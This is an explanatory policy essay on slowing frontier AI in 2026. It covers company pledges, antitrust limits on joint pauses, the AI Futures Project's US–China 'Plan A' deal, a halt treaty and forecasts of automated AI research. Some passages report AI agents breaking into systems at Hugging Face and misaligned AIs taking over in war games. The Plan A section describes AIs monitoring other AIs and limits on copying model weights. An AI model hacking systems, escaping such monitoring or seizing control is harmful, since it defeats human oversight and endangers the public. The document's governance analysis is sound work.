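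Security complicates the argument that followers slow down when the leader does. If American companies protect their models better, followers have to rely more on their own research, which widens the lead but gives them less reason to slow down with the leader. The argument may also stop working once AI can do most AI research, because a follower that copies such a model can use it to do research and may no longer need to copy anything else. This is why the theft of Agent-2 matters so much to DeepCent in *AI 2027*.

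### What companies promised in 2026

By the end of September 2026, companies and their staff had taken four joint or potentially joint steps towards a slower pace.

| Step | What it promises | Whether it depends on others | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nothing; employees ask the US government to support tools for pacing AI | Entirely, on governments | Nobody |
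| Amodei's September plan | Outside evaluators at Anthropic now; limits on pace if others join in | The limits do; the evaluators don't | Nobody, unless governments act |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Evaluators can publish criticism but can't stop work |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Each company can do this alone, but they will set standards together | Each company's board |

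Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and finally democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

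Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the plan but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding releases would give followers less to copy but would do little to slow the leader, which could still use its unreleased models to build better ones.

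Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who represent an authority that can give orders, Anthropic's evaluators can only report what they find, and the company chooses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

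Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

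*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This may well be true, and it makes coordination difficult, because evidence that would reassure a rival about how fast a company is going can also help the rival go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

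Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. The "Super Intelligence" in its title is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor what their models can do and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it too, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

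The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both comply while meeting very different standards. More importantly for lead time, none of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's main contribution to pacing may be the regular meetings where companies will discuss standards, since these could lead to something stricter.

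Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Amodei's essay partly supports this objection, since it presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, so a slowdown is easier for the leader to accept than for its competitors.

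### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Anthropic has offered to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same. Its lawyers might advise against signing such a deal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output.

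The danger depends on how companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who also pause work on similar models until it is safe to resume. The paper sets out four versions, and Felstead considers the legal risk of this kind of scheme:

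| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies agree to pause under certain conditions | High, because they promise each other to limit output |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The law requires companies to test and pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

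Companies can't easily solve this by drafting the agreement better. To make a pause work, they need firm commitments, duties to notify each other, verification and penalties for cheating. Each of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help either. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A court might be more sympathetic about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought or sold it. But a company would risk years of litigation and could have to pay triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government didn't.

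Before the pauses of 2026, AI companies already worried that working together on safety would attract the attention of competition authorities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance. By June 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidance could specify when courts should weigh a safety pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright, though it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

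*Racing to Ruin* suggests that companies might manage without an agreement if each could see immediately when the others stopped. Embedded evaluators could publish that information, and each company could decide how to respond. This would resemble the low-risk version of *Coordinated Pausing*. The more company leaders discussed their plans with one another beforehand, the more the arrangement would look like an agreement.

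### What a US law could add

If Congress ordered the pauses, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, and a company that slowed down would know that its American rivals had to slow down too. This would be closer to Greenblatt's Plan B. Under Amodei's proposal of 30 November, an expert agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without a matching improvement in safety, though he suggests no values for them. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and states could impose stricter rules.

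Some critics think this gives the government too much power, while others think it does too little. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects the big companies to write the rules in their own favour. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and that Casar argues slowing down isn't enough. thezvi supports the main ideas but doubts that the required risk reports would much affect a company determined to game them. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

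Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. This would delay progress by less than the length of the wait, because a company would keep working with its older model. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company makes 180 days' worth of progress at the human pace instead of 270. The new model then makes up the missing 90 days' worth in 30 days, so the delay is 30 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay the company by 72 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI was improving fastest. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by about 5 days in the first case and 11 in the second. Staff would still have the whole waiting period to study the new model, which is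 the rule's main purpose.

Over four generations of models, 90-day waits would add up to a delay of about four months in the slower case, which is shorter than the United States' lead of six to twelve months over China. In the faster case, the delay would be more than nine months, which could use up the whole lead. The United States would then have to abandon the rule, let China overtake it or persuade China to wait as well.

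## A verified agreement between governments

If the United States wants to slow down for longer than its lead over China lasts, China has to slow down too, and each government will suspect the other of cheating. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's story of a US–China deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, tries to address that suspicion in unusual detail. It is one version of what Greenblatt calls Plan A.

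Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the fictional American government makes only good decisions. Every other country acts in its own interest and tries to thwart the United States when doing so benefits it. The scenario can therefore help show whether a deal might hold if the United States wanted one, but not whether the United States will want one.

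### How the deal works

AI dominates the US presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president offers China a deal. China accepts because it shares some American fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would gain from an enforced tie. AI development then stops for about six months while the two governments set up ways to check on each other.

The two governments begin by controlling AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. The governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply. Existing chips are harder to control because inspectors have to find them. Most are in data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates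 that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

Owners then move their chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows both governments what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo discussed the plan in July on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in an interview titled *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. According to the podcast's summary, the equipment would initially cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

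Companies also have to publish their research, including how they train their models and which values they try to give them. A public website shows what each research data centre is doing in real time. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies keep their model weights secret so that terrorists can't strip out the safeguards. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed, because a company audited once a month could cheat between visits, and an auditor might mistake dangerous training for harmless alignment research. Rival companies would have the expertise to spot the difference and a motive to point it out. He also thinks this transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

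From the early 2030s, the two governments let AI become more capable up to a shared ceiling, which they raise together. Most of the progress comes from using more compute, with few new algorithms. Kokotajlo expects a bigger version of a familiar system to be only slightly riskier than the original, whereas the methods that kept the old system safe could fail on a new kind of system. Plentiful compute also makes the safety tax easier to accept. If an AI that reasons in readable text needs ten times as much compute as one that doesn't, developers have enough to use the readable one.

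*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the deal has no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo's account of a typical dispute supports this. In his example, a Chinese company develops a way for AIs to learn on the job, and the US government thinks it dangerous but the Chinese regulator doesn't. The two governments argue, and the United States might threaten to impose tariffs or, if it is frightened enough, to destroy Chinese data centres. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous.

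In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They think people can still control AI at this level, even if some of it is misaligned. The AIs work in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights to the outside would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor these AIs and report anything suspicious to people.

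The governments then use these AIs for alignment research, perhaps to design a new type of AI that researchers can prove is safe. By 2040 they trust the results enough to let aligned AIs block decisions such as an unprovoked nuclear launch, while people still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. The date is a storytelling choice, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs needed that long to be sure.

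### Why a broken deal could be worse than no deal

Chip factories keep working while the deal holds. If it collapses, companies resume the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped. Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson uses this estimate to work out what would happen to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030:

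| When the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed compared with 2030 | How long the explosion takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Kokotajlo's own example is milder. He suggests a year might shrink to a month by 2033. But unused algorithms build up along with compute, because companies publish new ones that regulators then forbid them to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. Many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to try.

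How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have killed everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the deal could eventually make one possible.

Under the plan, each country can disable the other's new data centres. New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from China, and new Chinese chips need messages from the United States. The countries also build their new data centres abroad, the United States perhaps in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could seize or destroy the other's chips without attacking its home territory. Each country keeps a reserve of chips that its rival can't disable, roughly equal to what it had before the deal, so if both countries disabled or destroyed each other's new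 chips, the race would resume with about as much compute as before.

The two sides would have to act very quickly. Davidson points out that a country planning to cheat could sabotage the monitoring, send troops to guard its data centres and copy its best models elsewhere before the other side reacted. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a few days of argument could be too long a delay.

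He worries most that the injured side would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its enemy to strike back, but here the country enforcing the deal would have to strike first. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's, so China might prefer to do nothing. China would also fall further behind. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but if only the reserves survived, China would have 8% and the United States 80%. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheating side could soon rebuild.

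Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, because otherwise countries might destroy each other's compute over a trade dispute. He argues that if other countries let the United States go ahead, they must have decided after years of open research that the danger was tolerable. This defence is reasonable if those countries have time to decide, but much weaker if the cheating is secret and they discover it halfway through a two-week intelligence explosion.

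Davidson would have governments start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting companies improve their algorithms slowly. If the deal collapsed, companies could not go much faster until they had built more data centres, which takes time. Governments could also switch to adding compute later, but they would struggle to remove data centres that had become valuable. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, nobody can uninvent them, and developers short of compute might give up readable reasoning. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal very reasonable. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A and only leans towards his own version.

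### What a country could do with hidden chips

Even if inspectors find 98.5% of the chips, China could use its undetected chips to build a dangerous military AI in secret. Alexander raises this possibility and reports that the AI Futures Project expects the effort to take more than a decade.

The main reason is a shortage of compute. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit) at the start of 2029. If China still has the 8% share it had before the deal, 1.5% of its stock is about 240,000. In the scenario's story about cheating, the secret project has about 500,000. In the comments on thezvi's survey of reactions, someone replying from the scenario's side estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute each leading company had before the deal.

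The rule that ten times the compute means five times the speed gives a rough estimate of the delay. A project with a tenth of the compute would be five times slower, and another threefold cut would slow it by a further factor of about 2.2, for a total of about 11. If a leading company was a year from superintelligence when the deal began, the secret project would need about 11 years. This estimate is much cruder than the group's own model but gives a similar answer.

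Better algorithms would shorten the wait because they get more out of the same chips. The same rule gives these results if the improvement is available from the start:

| What changes | Remaining disadvantage in compute | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 times | About 11 years |
| Inspectors miss twice as many chips | 15 times | About 6½ years |
| Algorithms become 3 times as efficient | 10 times | 5 years |
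| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient | 3 times | About 2 years |
| Algorithms become 30 times as efficient | None | 1 year |

A late improvement in algorithms would also help a secret project. If algorithms became ten times as efficient after five years, the project would finish a little over a year after the improvement. Under Plan A, the project could read about such an improvement on a public website, which is an important reason the plan relies on compute and holds back new algorithms.

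Kokotajlo replies that people who think a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should be even more afraid of what happens without a deal, because a leading company with far more chips could probably do it in a few months. He adds that governments can raise the ceiling faster if they suspect a secret project, to keep the open projects ahead. Both points are fair, but if a very efficient method appeared, the open projects could stay ahead only by giving up much of the extra time that the slowdown was supposed to provide.

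A secret project would also have difficulty using the best legal AIs for its research without being detected, because data centres monitor what people use them for. The reply to thezvi puts the chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The AI Futures Project says in *additional research for plan a* that team members had different intuitions about this while writing and that they remain substantially uncertain.

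Chip smuggling could prevent a deal from starting. If Chinese companies have smuggled in chips that even the Chinese government can't find, the government can't prove to the United States that it isn't hiding them. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

### The authors' odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, so the range may be out of date. He compares the roughly 15% chance of catastrophe that would remain under the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

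The 15% estimate looks low beside the group's reply to thezvi, which gives the deal about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. If a failed deal always returned the world to those conditions, the chance of the deal failing and catastrophe following would be more than 25%. The 15% makes sense only if a weakened deal is still much safer than none, if the extra years it provides greatly reduce the danger, or if Kokotajlo trusts the deal more than whoever wrote the reply.

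The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and those games went better on average. But in roughly two games, governments restricted compute without looking at what companies did with it, and alignment research made little progress. A new US administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. These games can show how a plan might fail, but the players knew they were in a game about AI risk, so the results are poor evidence of how often real governments would cooperate.

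### Halting instead of slowing down

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it any time soon. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they describe four ways governments could respond to advanced AI:

| Response | What governments do | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
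| Light touch | Regulate little and let companies compete | Loss of control; misuse of widely available AI |
| US national project | The United States races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | Loss of control; war with rivals; too much power in a few hands |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Misjudged progress; escalation to war |
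| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to restrict AI together, then halt frontier development | Cheating; a collapse of the agreement |

Barnett and Scher favour the off switch and consider the other three unacceptably risky. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more hopeful about sabotage. They propose a system like nuclear deterrence, in which any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project. Plan A combines parts of both responses. Under it, governments build the means to restrict AI and can destroy each other's new compute, but they agree in advance on how to do so and allow AI to keep improving.

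MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty for the halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or from using more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Even OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times the first limit. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI that governments considered safe.

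The treaty bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, while Plan A requires companies to publish their work. A ban makes it harder for a secret project to benefit from other people's discoveries, but governments would have to police research as well as data centres. Publication is easier to enforce and lets more people look for dangers, but it also reveals dangerous methods to everyone.

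The choice also depends on how long an agreement can last. Kokotajlo doubts that a full halt would last long enough, and fears that AI development would restart at full speed when it ended. He would consider switching to a halt if he were convinced that countries could make stable deals lasting decades. Slower progress at least gives governments a chance to solve alignment before the deal fails. As thezvi accepts, Plan A makes sense only if alignment is too hard to solve without a slowdown but easy enough to solve during one.

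### Objections to the plan

A new method, such as one that copies how the brain learns, could make compute limits useless. A commenter defending the scenario under thezvi's survey replied that such leaps are rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. The commenter would worry more if someone showed why Plan A would lead to much more effort on the search. One reason is that by the mid-2030s the plan includes millions or billions of AIs as capable as the best human researchers. They are supposed to work on alignment and other approved problems, but they could come across a more efficient method while doing so.

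Others think governments will never agree to any of this. Kokotajlo replies that a crisis can quickly change what governments will accept. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union became allies only after Hitler attacked the Soviet Union. He also cites the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation but then stopped the deployment of a Claude model because users might get around its safeguards. In his war games, the United States and China often agree to shut AI down, but usually too late.

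A crisis might not align the interests of the United States and China. According to thezvi, some critics expect China to accept equality but not permanent inferiority, while the United States insists on staying ahead. In that case, no terms would satisfy both. Still, thezvi thinks an agreement would be difficult but possible, because each side would have so much to gain. Verification alone would be enough only if the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

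A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement finds it strange that the US government doesn't take over the AI companies. It has the legal means, many voters dislike the companies, and a candidate who promised a takeover could win votes from rivals with more complicated plans. The reader doubts that a government would make a deal with China over such a powerful technology and let private companies keep control of it. Inspectors could still verify an agreement after a takeover, since they can monitor a data centre whoever owns it. But a takeover would undermine the plan's aim of keeping several independent developers, and the government might resist publishing research that it considered a military secret.

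This leads to the worry that the plan gives governments too much power. Kokotajlo says it doesn't create a global regulator, because each country regulates its own companies. He argues that it makes dictatorship less likely, because a six-month lead could be enough to take over the world during an intelligence explosion but matters much less at a slower pace. If companies have to publish the values they give their AIs, it is also harder for a president or chief executive to make those AIs secretly loyal to them. Still, in one of his war games, people aligned the AIs, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

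Davidson fears a Chinese dictatorship more. The plan lets China catch up on algorithms and narrow the gap in compute, so it would be better placed to win if the deal failed and nobody destroyed the new data centres. He thinks this could put the world under one dictator. Even so, he expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance.

Slowing AI down delays its benefits, but people who want cures and cheap goods would lose little by waiting if the economy can grow as fast as the scenario forecasts. In the scenario, it is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap growth at 100% a year. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government supports people with a share of the proceeds. Many economists would doubt that such fast growth is possible, and thezvi himself considers the forecast optimistic.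 He adds that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since it would impose heavy controls to prevent a danger that isn't close.

Going too slowly is also dangerous. Arms agreements can collapse after a few years or decades, a secret project gets closer to success each year, and chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university could train a dangerous AI on its own computers, inspectors would be unlikely to find every project. Alexander also wants AI's help with threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which remain during any delay. He thinks these considerations favour finishing within a decade or two.

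### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to something far more modest. After President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They differ slightly on timing, since the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it in November.

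Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report from 11 November, covers a speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had established the dialogue. He expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in charge of AI. He said they were still setting up the incident channel. His remarks don't establish whether the promised exchange had taken place.

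The September announcement gave no start date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

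A working channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is useful even if both continue to race. It would not provide for chip counts, data centre inspections or limits on training. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kokotajlo thinks China is unlikely to want a deal while it believes that and doesn't take loss of control seriously.

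## Forecasting the path without coordination

If governments never agree to slow down, or agree too late, what matters is how soon AI would automate its own development. The AI Futures Project has tried to calculate this with its *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025 and revised several times since.

### How the model turns trends into dates

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the compute used to train an AI with the efficiency of its algorithms. If better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, its effective compute has risen tenfold. The forecasters link effective compute to ability through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the current score at 161, growing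 by 15 points a year.

AI automates coding first. For each level of effective compute, the forecasters estimate how much coding a company's staff and AI agents can do together. More coding means more experiments and better algorithms, which raise effective compute further. This stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.

AI then has to match people's "research taste", their judgement about which experiments are worth running. Compute limits the number of experiments, so choosing good ones matters a lot. The forecasters guess that the best researcher's taste is about four times as valuable as a typical researcher's.

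Once AI has the best taste as well, the feedback loop no longer needs people, though progress can still slow if finding good ideas gets harder too fast. In August the forecasters added a delay to this loop, because a company has to train a model before it benefits from new algorithms. The delay made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast.

Each forecaster chooses a range for the uncertain inputs, then adjusts the resulting spread of dates by hand. Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too high and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later in case the model contained mistakes or a shortage of training data slowed progress.

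### Three ways to date the automated coder

Nobody knows how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so the forecasters estimate it from three different trends.

The forecasters start with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They extend the trend until it reaches the length they think an automated coder would need. They disagree about that length and admit that any finite length might be too short. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required length from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings his forecast date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

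The forecasters now prefer coding speed-up, which is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives very different dates:

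| Assumption | Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic staff are right about their own speed-up | 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| AI barely helps yet | 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| The speed-up grows as fast as staff surveys suggest | 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
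| An automated coder needs the full model's figure | 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The 1.04 is the bottom of the range METR found in a study of developers. METR thinks that study underestimated the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The 4 is the average Anthropic's staff reported in April. Disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore moves the date by more than two and a half years.

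The third trend is revenue. So far the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than coding speed, but it also depends on profit margins and how much compute a company reserves for its customers.

The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August revision moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

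### What "technically feasible" leaves out

Until August it was unclear what the forecasters had assumed about human choices when they gave these dates. They had not thought much about whether to allow for non-technical slowdowns such as regulation, and some had assumed there would be none, although the group's supplementary material implied that they had allowed for them. They now forecast what will happen if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

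The business-as-usual path differs from that one because a self-interested company also spends compute on its customers, assigns good researchers to products and sometimes pauses research after an accident. By the group's rule that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, a company that moved half of its research compute to customers would progress almost 40% more slowly. Pauses like those of 2026 have a smaller effect. If a company stopped all research for six weeks every year, 21 months of progress would take about 24 months.

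The forecasts are probably closer to business as usual than their stated condition suggests. The trends come from companies that were already serving customers and developing products, so extending those trends assumes that the companies will keep dividing their resources in much the same way. The forecast dates would be too early if companies became more commercial or more cautious, and too late if they moved compute from customers to research.

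FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the research behind *AI 2027*, has argued that commercial success may draw companies away from the race to automate research. A company that can make a fortune from ordinary AI products may concentrate on those instead.

The evidence from 2026 so far mostly counts against FutureSearch's view. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Anthropic's research sped up during the same boom, and the company used its best models for research before selling them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR traced the recent acceleration to unreleased models, three of which finished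 training between July and October. FutureSearch could still be right about companies less focused on research than Anthropic, or about Anthropic itself once its new public shareholders expect profits.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November the group revised its forecasts again, mainly because of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a chart in which scores rise by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated that the pace had increased 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting acceleration.

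The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The calculation takes overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast and attributes 80% of the increase to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. But if overall progress were 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation would give about 1.3, roughly the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, according to thezvi,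 had expected for 2026.

A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is a much larger gain than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, so doubling the work they can do usually produces less than double the progress.

The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods for dating the superhuman researcher gave these results:

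| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI has good enough research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
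| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

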